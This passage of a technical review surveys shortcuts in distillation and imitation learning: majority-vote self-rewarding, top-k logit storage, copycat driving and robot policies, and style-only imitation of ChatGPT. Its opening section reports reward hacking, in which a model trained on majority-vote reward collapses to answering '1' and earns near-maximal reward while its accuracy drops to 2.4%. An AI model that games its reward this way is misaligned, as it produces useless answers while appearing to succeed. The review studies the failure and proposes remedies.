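A fixed teacher limits how much the student can gain from this shortcut, since the student can't change how often the teacher chooses "complaint". The limit disappears when the student's own outputs determine the target. Some researchers train reasoning models without an answer key by sampling several answers to a question and rewarding those that match the most common one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) argued in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that this reward makes a model collapse onto its most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

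Their proof takes a single question $x$ and calls the model's most likely answer $y^*$. If $y^*$ always wins the vote, it is the only answer that earns a reward. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes its log-probability by approximately

$$\eta\,\pi(y^*\mid x)\,\big\|\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x)\big\|^2,$$

which is never negative. The log-probability keeps rising and can't go above zero, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probability of $y^*$ tends to 1.

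The argument has two gaps. The most likely answer doesn't win every vote when the sample is small, and a quantity that keeps rising can level off below its maximum. *PowerFlow* (2026) contains a more careful theorem for an idealised version of the training, in which each update uses the average reward over all possible samples. If the model starts with one most likely answer and gives every other answer some probability, all the probability ends up on the answer that was most likely at the start.

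*Co-RL* (2026) proves that when there are only two possible answers and the correct one starts with a probability below one half, its probability keeps falling. Adding more samples to the vote makes the target less likely to be correct. If the correct answer starts at 40%, a vote among three samples picks it 35% of the time, and a vote among fifteen picks it only 21% of the time.

These results concern one question at a time, and each question could collapse onto a different answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how a model can arrive at the same answer for every question. The model uses the same weights for all questions, so an update that makes "1" more likely on one question can make it more likely on the others, where it then wins more votes. Training of this kind usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty adds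 up over tokens, so changing the few tokens of the final answer incurs a much smaller penalty than changing the long reasoning before it.

Ye and colleagues observed this collapse in a small Qwen3 model trained on mathematics problems. By the end of training, it answered "1" to nearly everything. Its average reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996, close to the maximum of 2, while its accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%. About 2.4% of the correct answers in the data were 1, so a student that ignored the input and always answered 1 would have the same accuracy. Although 1 was not a common correct answer, any answer earns full reward once every sample agrees on it.

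A model can still reason correctly after its final answers have collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reproduces two responses from a model trained on science questions with the majority reward. In one, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. In the other, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses received full reward.

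However, the single-question proofs don't explain why majority rewards often work well at first. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) used the same sampled responses to compute the weight update under majority answers and under correct answers. On five models, the two average updates pointed in the same direction to within measurement error. The reason is that a question has very little influence on its own answer. At ordinary batch sizes, it accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

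This works as long as the errors in the votes are unrelated, so that their effects cancel. Wilson and colleagues could flip 30% of the correct labels at random without changing the direction of the update. When they flipped the same share using one rule for all questions, based on response length, the update lost that direction. A model that answers "1" to everything makes the same error on almost every question, so its errors don't cancel either. The two findings are therefore compatible, because cancellation protects a model only until one wrong answer becomes frequent across many questions. Even without a collapse, training on correct answers gave better final results in Wilson and colleagues' runs.

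As a remedy, Ye and colleagues leave the answer tokens out of the update, so the reward can act only through the reasoning. On the same small model, this averaged 35.2% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6% for training on correct answers. With the ordinary majority reward, the best version saved before the collapse averaged 32.6%.

### Looking up the last few words

Most students can use some of the input, so the derivation above applies separately to each group of inputs the student cannot distinguish. A student that receives only the last three tokens maximizes top-1 agreement by outputting the token the teacher most often chooses after those three. This is an n-gram model, which amounts to a large table of short phrases and their usual continuations. It can complete "the United States of" without any understanding, and a great deal of other text can be completed the same way.

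Suppose the next token can be predicted from the previous few words at 80% of positions, while the other 20% require more computation, such as adding two numbers or working out whom a pronoun refers to. Two student models do equally well on the 80%.

| Student | Agreement on the 80% | Agreement on the 20% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up phrases | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| Also computes | 95% | 85% | 93% |

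The overall scores are 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 10 = 78% and 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 85 = 93%, so a 75-point difference in the ability that matters shrinks to 15 points. The first student could also appear to improve, reaching 82%, just by perfecting its table without adding any computation.

The difference grows again when a task needs several computed tokens in a row. If a solution depends on five of them and the errors are independent, the second student gets all five right 44% of the time, and the first does so once in 100,000 attempts. Correcting for chance agreement based on how common each output is would remove the credit for always answering "complaint" but leave most of the credit for looking up phrases.

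### How often copying predicts a large model's tokens

The 95% in this example is invented, but speculative decoding, a method of generating text faster, provides real measurements of how well simple copying predicts a large model. A fast drafter proposes several tokens, the large model checks them all in one pass, and the software keeps them up to the first rejection. *AdaSpark* (2026) states that under greedy decoding, in which the large model always outputs its most likely token, a drafted token is accepted only if it is the large model's top choice. The acceptance rate is then the top-1 agreement between the drafter and the large model on the tokens checked.

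When the large model samples its tokens instead, the rate is the overlap between the two distributions. *LK Losses* (2026) gives it as

$$\alpha=\sum_a\min\big(q(a),\,p(a)\big),$$

where $q$ is the drafter's distribution and $p$ the large model's. If the drafter gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the large model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the acceptance rate is 0.6 + 0.1 = 70%. Acceptance rates from the two kinds of decoding are therefore not directly comparable.

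The simplest drafter looks up repeated text instead of running a neural network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as storing short runs of tokens from the prompt and the text generated so far. Whenever the latest tokens match the start of a stored run, the drafter proposes the token that followed last time. This takes almost no compute and typically makes generation 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

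*Hybrid Spark* (2026) reports that, under greedy decoding, the large model accepted over 99% of the copied tokens proposed when the text had already been repeating an earlier passage for more than 30 tokens. For shorter repeats, it accepted 86% of the first tokens proposed and 89% to 96% of the later ones. The rates for later tokens are higher because they count only drafts whose earlier tokens were all accepted, and a passage that has repeated for a few tokens will probably keep repeating.

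All of these rates apply only where the software found a match, so they don't give the share of a whole text that copying would predict. That share depends on how much the text repeats itself. It will be high when a model returns an edited version of a long document, and low when it answers a new question. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) found far lower acceptance rates for n-gram drafters than for small neural ones. A table of phrases therefore imitates a large model poorly overall, but extremely well on repetitive text, and a test set with many repeated passages would overstate how well it imitates the model in general.

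In speculative decoding, a wrong guess by the small model only wastes time, because the large model replaces it. When people use a student model in place of its teacher, the teacher does not correct the student's errors.

### Training on the top tokens only

Developers can also build a preference for frequent outputs into the targets if, to save space, they store only the teacher's $k$ highest probabilities at each position and treat the rest as zero. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the full probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would take up 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Llama 3, a model family from Meta.

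Write $t_i$ for the teacher's probability of token $i$, $p_i$ for the student's, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the stored tokens. The loss and its gradient with respect to the student's logit $z_j$ are

$$L=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}}t_i\log\frac{t_i}{p_i},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=\Big(\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}}t_i\Big)p_j-t_j,$$

with $t_j$ set to zero for tokens outside $\mathcal{S}$. With the full distribution the sum in brackets would be 1, and the gradient would vanish when $p_j=t_j$. Here the sum is less than 1, and the gradient vanishes only when the student gives nothing to the missing tokens and scales up the others:

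$$p_j=\frac{t_j}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}}t_i}\quad\text{for } j\in\mathcal{S}.$$

Suppose the teacher gives its top three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.2. If only the top three probabilities are stored, they add up to 0.8, so a student trained on them with cross-entropy loss learns to scale them up to 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 and to give every other token a probability near zero.

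| | First token | Second | Third | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Student | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

The student has perfect top-1 agreement and ranks the top three tokens correctly, but it never produces the tokens that the teacher produces a fifth of the time. Training would push even an exact copy of the teacher away from the right values. At the teacher's own probabilities, the gradient for the first token is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the next step raises its logit and lowers those of the unlisted tokens. The distorted student has a loss of −0.18, which is better than the exact copy's loss of 0.

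The rescaled loss described earlier puts no pressure on the total probability of the other tokens, whereas this one drives it to zero.

Anshumann and colleagues measured the effect on a student with 300 million parameters and a teacher with 3 billion. Storing 12 tokens gave a loss on ordinary text of 2.87, worse than the 2.81 the student reached without a teacher. The student reached 2.75 with the full distribution and needed about 300 stored tokens to come close. They then trained a student with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the teacher. In the table, calibration error is the average difference between the student's confidence and its accuracy. Acceptance, their measure of agreement, is how often the teacher accepts the student's tokens in speculative decoding.

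| Training targets | Loss on text | Calibration error | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no teacher | 2.37 | 0.3% | 71.1% |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.50 | 4.7% | 73.0% |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.40 | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| About 12 tokens drawn at random | 2.35 | 0.2% | 73.2% |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 0.2% | 73.4% |

The top-12 student scored almost as well on acceptance as the student trained on everything, but it had the worst loss on text of the five. Acceptance varied little among the students, and even the one that never saw the teacher's outputs reached 71.1%. Compared with that student, the top-12 student did slightly better on standard language-understanding tests (56.6 against 55.6) but worse when a larger model graded its written answers (58.0 against 60.2).

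The remedy in the fourth row is to sample tokens from the teacher's distribution and store how often each appears. In 50 draws from the teacher above, the first token would appear about 25 times, the second 10, the third 5, and other tokens about 10 times in total. A token with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from most sets of draws, but its share would still average 0.01 over many positions. The gradient is also correct on average because it depends linearly on the targets.

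At any single position, the top 12 tokens are closer to the teacher's distribution than 12 random ones. But the error from using the top tokens always favors the most likely tokens, so it builds up over training. The random errors cancel, much like the unrelated wrong votes in majority training. Anshumann and colleagues checked this by comparing each method's update with the one from the full distribution. The update from the top 12 tokens was 58 degrees off, and the update from the top 300 was 30 degrees off. The update from 12 random tokens was 4 degrees off.

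They also tried simpler repairs, one of which adds a single "ghost" token that stands for everything outside the list, so that the student learns how much probability belongs there. This fixed the calibration and recovered a good part of the loss, but not all of it, because the student still had no information about which unlisted tokens were plausible.

### Confident tokens can still teach

On-policy distillation already comes close to ignoring easy tokens in training and concentrating on the hard ones, which may seem sensible if easy tokens account for most of the score. In *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a student gave more than 0.9 probability to about 72% of the tokens it generated, but those tokens supplied only 2.4% of the total gradient.

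The cause is partly the form of the loss. When the student samples token $y$, the gradient with respect to that token's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}=-A\,(1-p_S),$$

where $A$ is the token's advantage and $p_S$ is the student's probability for it. The factor $1-p_S$ shrinks towards zero as the student becomes confident, even if the teacher disagrees. If the student gives a token 0.95 and the teacher gives it 0.70, the gradient is about 0.015. If they give 0.35 and 0.10, the difference in probability is the same, but the gradient is 0.81, more than fifty times as large.

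A small gradient therefore doesn't prove that a token has nothing to teach. Cao and colleagues tested this by training a student *only* on tokens to which it gave more than 0.9. It still improved substantially in mathematics, though less than a student trained on all tokens. They then replaced the loss with one that treats each sampled token as a yes-or-no prediction. With $p_T$ for the teacher's probability, it is

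$$L=-p_T\log p_S-(1-p_T)\log(1-p_S),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}=p_S-p_T.$$

Both examples above now have a gradient of 0.25. The confident tokens' share of the total rose from 2.4% to 46.5%. The student's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.4% with the standard loss to 51.8%. Removing the factor $1-p_S$ from the standard gradient gave 49.1%, so that factor explains much of the improvement. The gains were smaller with three other teacher-student pairs, between 1.0 and 2.1 points.

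This is good evidence against discarding confident tokens, but it doesn't make a high agreement score more trustworthy. Cao and colleagues sorted tokens by the student's confidence, not by whether the previous few words determine them. A student that relies on common phrases can be both very confident and wrong at the positions that need computation. Some of the useful corrections may come from those positions, where the student gave the usual continuation a high probability and the teacher did not.

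## Copying the previous action instead of reacting to the situation

A student whose input includes its own recent history can repeat its last action, which is a better shortcut than always giving the most frequent output. Drivers and robots rarely change actions from one fraction of a second to the next, so in an expert's recordings the previous action nearly always predicts the next one.

Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames and the expert brakes in 200 of them (2%), in ten stops of 20 frames each. The expert's action then changes only 20 times. Of three student models to compare, one responds to the road and makes random errors in 1% of frames.

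| Student | All frames matched | Braking frames matched | Starts of braking matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 98% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Repeats the previous action | 99.8% | 95% | 0 of 10 |
| Watches the road | 99% | 99% | about 10 of 10 |

The student that copies the previous action has the best overall score, but in the recording it is copying the expert's actions. On the road it copies its own, so if the car sets off without braking, it never brakes.

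A student that outputs probabilities can take the same shortcut. If it uses only the previous action, it learns a probability of about 0.1% per frame for starting to brake and 95% for continuing. Its average loss is 0.012, compared with 0.098 for a student that predicts a 2% chance of braking on every frame. If it samples its actions, it brakes 2% of the time, in stops that last 20 frames on average, as the expert does, but the timing of its stops is unrelated to what is happening on the road.

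Real recordings are less extreme. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, used 100 hours of simulated driving by a scripted program. The steering and acceleration command hardly changed between consecutive frames 69% of the time and changed substantially 9% of the time.

The student can infer the previous action from two camera images or a speed reading, even if it never receives that action directly. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) named one result the inertia problem. A student learns that a stationary car stays stationary, so it may never start again after stopping. More data can make such students worse, because most additional driving repeats the same few simple behaviours.

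### When more input makes a student worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a general form of the problem, called causal confusion, in which a student fails because it mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. In the paper's example, a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A student that sees the light can learn to brake when it is on, and so drives worse than one that can't see the dashboard.

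The experiments used five tasks: MountainCar (a weak car has to climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were policies trained with reinforcement learning. One group of students also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the game screen. The other group received random noise in place of the number, or the game screen without the symbol.

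Both groups had almost no error on new recordings of the expert. When they acted for themselves, the students with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match the other group or never matched it. In Pong, they had lower error on the recordings but earned less reward.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A student that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not (perplexity 0.83 versus 0.99, where lower is better), but it drove only about half as far and had more collisions (6.5 versus 3.4).

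Recordings alone may not show which inputs matter. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's next action, while one of the two true causes shared only 0.38. After de Haan and colleagues accounted for the preceding state and action, all three inputs shared almost nothing with the next action, so none would have counted as a cause under a standard statistical test. The test fails because the preceding state and action fully determine the car's current state, which therefore adds no information.

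Their repair therefore requires experiments. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs:

$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big)$$

Here $X$ is the list of inputs, and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that keeps some inputs and hides the others. Training draws $G$ at random. MountainCar has three inputs, including the previous action, so the network contains eight policies, one for each possible $G$. De Haan and colleagues then chose among them in one of two ways.

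- **Acting in the environment.** They ran policies with different subsets, recorded the total reward of each run, and estimated how much each input contributed to it.
- **Querying the expert.** They collected situations in which the policies disagreed most, asked the expert what it would do there, and kept the subset that best predicted the answers.

After tens of runs, the first method brought students on MountainCar and Hopper close to the performance of students without the extra input. The subset of inputs it chose left out the previous action. Expert queries helped less, but they took far fewer answers than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. They did not work on the Atari games.

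The method also needs inputs that separate causes from everything else. For the games, another network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together with a fixed rotation, the student's reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. This is a serious limit for real robots, because camera images don't separate causes in this way.

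### The copycat problem

In those experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the student the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied students that could infer it from recent observations. They expected these students to copy the previous action when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the observations reveal them.

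Their experts were again policies trained with reinforcement learning, on six simulated robot tasks. The experts saw everything, but the students saw only the positions of the robot's joints, so they needed at least two consecutive observations to work out speeds. To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. The students' actions were easier to predict than the experts' on all six tasks. On the Hopper task, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the student. Some students trained to make a robot called HalfCheetah run never got it moving.

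Adding more history raised these students' average reward on five of the six tasks. On HalfCheetah, it rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert. The students benefited from the information about speed while also copying the previous action, so an improvement after adding history doesn't rule out the shortcut.

To prevent this copying, Wen and colleagues train a second network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from the student's internal features. The student learns to predict the expert's next action while preventing that recovery. Because consecutive actions are similar, removing all information about the previous action would also remove information useful for predicting the next one. The adversary therefore also receives the next action, so the student only has to remove information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide.

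With an additional limit on how much information the features can carry, the average reward rose from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. DAgger with 1,000 expert queries reached 1,120 on Hopper and 2,170 on Walker2d. The adversary alone raised the reward on Hopper to 683, although the student's error on held-out expert actions was ten times as large as before, so choosing between the two students by that error would have selected the one with the lower reward.

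### Predicting the change in action

The adversary was hard to train on images, and in Chuang and colleagues' driving tests it did worse than ordinary imitation with history. They split the student in two instead. A memory network sees the recent images and learns to predict the residual, which is the difference between the next action and the previous one:

$$r_t=a_t-a_{t-1}$$

Repeating the previous action doesn't help with this target. A policy network then receives the current image and the memory network's features, and predicts the whole action. Training the policy network can't change the memory network, which would otherwise start passing on the previous action again.

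The driving expert was the scripted program, which had access to the positions and speeds of all nearby cars and pedestrians. In dense traffic, each student attempted 25 routes in four kinds of weather, for 100 runs in total.

| Student | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 |
| Recent images | 34.1 |
| Recent images, with DAgger (150,000 queries) | 42.7 |
| Residual method | 52.0 |

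The memory network alone completed no runs, since a predicted change is little use without a view of the present scene.

Chuang and colleagues also tested directly for copying. They took moments when the car was moving and the student chose to keep driving, then replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. The ordinary student with history stopped in 41% of cases, although nothing in the scene required it. The residual student stopped in 16%, so the method reduced copying without eliminating it. A simpler remedy, which gives more weight to frames where the expert's action changes, lowered the rate from 41% to 23%.

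None of these remedies has become standard. *BPP* (2026) reports that most high-performing robot policies still use only the current observation, partly because adding history often makes them worse.

### The same history with a different goal

A model that copies its previous action can still score well on ordinary recordings, because the recorded future usually continues the recorded past. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, kept the first second of recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset and changed the destination. They searched over lane changes, turns and driving straight on, which expanded 3,888 scenarios to about 9,096. The planner had learned from the recorded movements of real road users, so it was mostly imitating people.

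The planner reached 51.0% of the original destinations, but only 20.6% of those in the enlarged set. Zhou and colleagues say this comparison is unfair because the planner followed the most probable of its six predicted paths. When they selected the path that ended closest to the destination, it reached 30.8%. A planner that added reinforcement learning reached 49.6%, but left the road in 27% of scenarios, compared with 9% for imitation alone.

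The benchmark is weaker evidence of copying than its title suggests. The imitation planner never received the destination as an input, while the planner with reinforcement learning did. Some new destinations also required manoeuvres that are rare in the data, so a student could fail at them even if it reacted to the road instead of copying its previous action.

### A shortcut that more data cannot remove

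In the cases so far, the copied input happens to predict the expert's action, but Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found a case in which it is part of the training target. A large robot model with fixed weights proposes an action $a_b$. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over and performs $a_h$ instead. A small module learns the correction $\Delta^*=a_h-a_b$, which the robot later adds to the large model's proposals.

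It seems natural to show the module the proposal it has to correct. But then its error can be rewritten as

$$\Delta(a_b,\ldots)-(a_h-a_b)=\big(a_b+\Delta(a_b,\ldots)\big)-a_h.$$

The right side is the error of a policy that tries to produce the operator's whole action. Since $a_b$ is among the module's inputs, every such policy corresponds to exactly one correction module with the same error on every example. Learning the correction is therefore the same problem as imitating the operator from scratch. If the large model proposes moving 5 millimetres and the operator moves 3, the target is 3 − 5 = −2. The module can get the −5 by reversing the sign of its input, which cancels the large model's proposal instead of improving it, but then it has to learn the 3 from the camera images.

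Guo and colleagues conclude that no amount of data removes this shortcut, because it is an exact solution of the training problem. They are right, but more data would still make the module better at imitating the operator. In practice, the robot fails because a small module trained on a few takeovers is a poor replacement for a large model, not because the theorem makes failure inevitable.

The experiment supports this explanation. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding a correction module that did not receive the proposed action as input raised the success rate to 95.0%, while adding one that did receive it lowered the rate to 40.0%. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target and made small movements back and forth until time ran out.

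### Causal confusion or covariate shift

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) attribute the earlier failures to covariate shift and reject the causal explanation. Under covariate shift, the student's inputs stop resembling its training data, as they did for the car that drifted towards the kerb.

Their argument starts from the fact that de Haan and colleagues' students could observe everything that influenced the expert. There was no hidden common cause, so the expert's action in a state $s$ has the same distribution whether the state arose naturally or someone set it:

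$$P(a\mid do(s))=P(a\mid s)$$

A student that can represent the expert's policy would then learn it from unlimited data covering every state, even with the previous action among its inputs. If the student fails, it either has too little data or can't represent the policy. Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden cause would change this conclusion.

They distinguish three regimes. In the easy one, the student can represent the expert exactly, and more data is enough. In the hard one, it can't, and the expert never visits some of the states that the student reaches, so the student needs new answers from the expert, as in DAgger. Between these lies a "Goldilocks" regime, in which the expert occasionally visits every state the student will reach. If the student visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, and one wrong action costs at most $u$, the student's extra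 cost over $T$ steps is at most

$$\min(TCu\epsilon,\;T^2\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is its error rate on the expert's data. For $T=1{,}000$, $\epsilon=0.0001$, $C=10$ and $u=1$, the bound is 1 instead of 100. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to find out which states the student visits, and then giving the expert's recordings of those states more weight. This requires no further questions to the expert.

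They also trained students to imitate reinforcement-learning experts on common benchmarks, with and without the previous action as an input. On MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found that including the previous action clearly hurt performance, the average reward was −105.4 with it and −107.8 without it. On Walker2d, the average was 4,451 with it and 5,349 without it, but results varied too much between runs to show a real difference. Adding the previous action is therefore not always harmful, and its effect depends on the network and how well its training goes.

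The two explanations overlap in the braking example. An expert who always brakes in time never records a frame in which a pedestrian is close and the car has not begun to brake. We can attribute the student's failure to mistaking the previous action for a cause, or to a lack of data from situations that would have corrected this mistake. Both explanations predict that the student will score well on recordings and fail on the road, and that training on the expert's actions in situations the student reaches will help, so these results don't distinguish between the explanations.

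*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) separates the question of what the expert would do if someone set the state from the question of how the student behaves when its inputs come from a different environment. More recordings of the same kind could help distinguish the explanations. If the expert reacts to something the student can't see, the previous action carries information about it, and even a perfect learner with unlimited data will keep using that action. If nothing is hidden, the failure should shrink as the recordings cover more states.

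The most detailed evidence comes from a simulated drone that flew through forests. The expert was a planning program with a full map, while the student had only a forward camera with a 73-degree view. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained the student on about 5.5 million frames. The student's median error on new expert frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of its 60 missions.

Lee then swapped single inputs between the expert's frames. Replacing the last command changed the student's output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the image or the goal changed it by 0.01. Because the test used the expert's frames, it shows that the student had learned to copy before any drift in flight. Spencer and colleagues also say that students come to rely on inputs that predict the expert's actions well, so this result doesn't refute them. When Lee withheld the last command,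 the student copied the measured velocity instead.

One round of DAgger raised success to 21.1% of 180 missions. Success fell to 12.8% after a second round, and four variants of a third round reached between 11.1% and 15.6%. The student's error in states it had reached itself stayed near 0.5 metres per second. A shortage of labelled states doesn't easily explain this, since each round added more.

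Missing information might explain the student's errors. In the states that the first DAgger student reached, the expert planner's chosen direction lay outside the camera's view, or had no valid depth reading, in 34% of frames, compared with 3.7% on the expert's own flights. The expert was often responding to trees that the student could not see at that moment. But Lee trained each version only once, and the network may also have been too small or poorly trained.

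Repeating the DAgger rounds with a student that also receives the map would test whether success stalled because the student lacked information. If success then rose with every round, missing information would probably be the cause. If it stalled again, the cause would more likely be the network or its training.

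## Learning the style of answers without the skill behind them

A student model that drives by repeating its last action earns most of its score on the many frames in which nothing changes. Text is similarly imbalanced, because most tokens in a chatbot's answer carry its tone, layout and grammar, and only a few determine whether it is correct.

The usual loss gives every token the same weight. *Skip-Thinking* (2025) writes it for a student that learns to produce the teacher's reasoning and then the answer. For one response of $n$ tokens it is

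$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi_S(y_t\mid h_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the teacher's token and $h_t$ its prefix. Suppose a response has 500 tokens, and 10 of them, such as names and numbers, decide whether it is right.

| Student | Loss per style token | Loss per deciding token | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.53 |
| Learns the style only | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.55 |
| Learns both | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.49 |

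Even for the student that learns both, style accounts for 94% of the improvement.

Even when the loss weights every token equally, tokens that the student predicts badly have larger gradients. Training therefore keeps correcting the student on the tokens that determine whether an answer is correct, even after it has learned the style. But these corrections have little in common, so each one helps with few other responses. Learning to open with a summary and then number the points improves the prediction of thousands of responses, whereas learning the date of one treaty helps with very few. A student can therefore pick up the style from a modest amount of text and still lack most of the facts.

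### The imitators of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024, first released in 2023). They collected about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. They then trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two of Meta's LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

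About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Ratings by GPT-4 showed the same trends.

On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions, coding and school mathematics, however, the imitators did no better than the same models before imitation, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

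The style had improved. The table's last column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough upper limit.

| Measure | LLaMA-13B | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

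In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitator both give an opening paragraph, a numbered list and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitator's is completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can judge the answers by little besides their style.

More imitation data barely changed the ratings and didn't help on the benchmarks, but a larger base model improved both. Gudibande and colleagues argue that this is because a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, which uses perhaps a thousand times as much text as fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to use that knowledge. They add that imitating a more knowledgeable teacher may even train a student to guess, because the student has to produce facts it hasn't learned.

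Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples resembling Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 27%. That few examples can't contain many of the facts in the test, and the benchmark accepts only exact matches, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer in a few words. For the same reason, part of the earlier decline may be due to chatty answers rather than lost knowledge.

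### Length without a sense of difficulty

Since 2025, many students have imitated reasoning models, which write out step-by-step working (a chain of thought) before they answer. Long working is part of these teachers' style, but a good teacher also writes more when a problem is harder. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* by Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated whether students also learn to write more for harder problems.

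Their two hypotheses are named after Chinese idioms. In the first idiom, someone tries to copy the way people walk in Handan, fails, and forgets his own way of walking. The matching hypothesis predicts that students learn to write at length without adjusting the length to the problem, and may lose some of their earlier ability to adjust it. The second idiom describes a dye that is bluer than the indigo plant it comes from. Its hypothesis predicts that students match or surpass the teacher at judging how difficult a problem is.

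As a measure of difficulty, Hu and colleagues used the time that people in an earlier study had taken over the same 448 problems, which covered arithmetic, syllogisms, formal logic, comparisons between people and everyday judgements. For each model they computed

$$r=\mathrm{Corr}\big(\log C,\ \log \mathit{RT}\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of tokens of reasoning and $\mathit{RT}$ is the human reaction time. They tested 14 models: the teacher DeepSeek-R1, six of its students with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, six instruction-tuned models from the same families as the students, and DeepSeek-V3.

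| Models | Correlation with human time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Students of R1 | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The students were more accurate than the instruction-tuned models, but their effort matched how difficult humans found the problems less closely. Their effort also didn't resemble that of their teacher, R1, any more closely. The correlation with R1's pattern of effort across problems was 0.32 for the students and 0.39 for the instruction-tuned models, though that difference could be due to chance.

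These results favour the first hypothesis, but the mechanism that Hu and colleagues propose doesn't follow from them. They conclude that distillation multiplies a model's output length by about 2.44, whatever the difficulty of the problem. That number comes from a line fitted to six pairs of models, using one average of tokens per correct answer for each model, so it can't show how length changed on individual problems. A fixed multiplier also couldn't have lowered the correlation, because $\log(2.44\,C)=\log 2.44+\log C$. Adding the same constant to $\log C$ for every problem leaves $r$ unchanged, so the students must have changed *which* problems received long answers.

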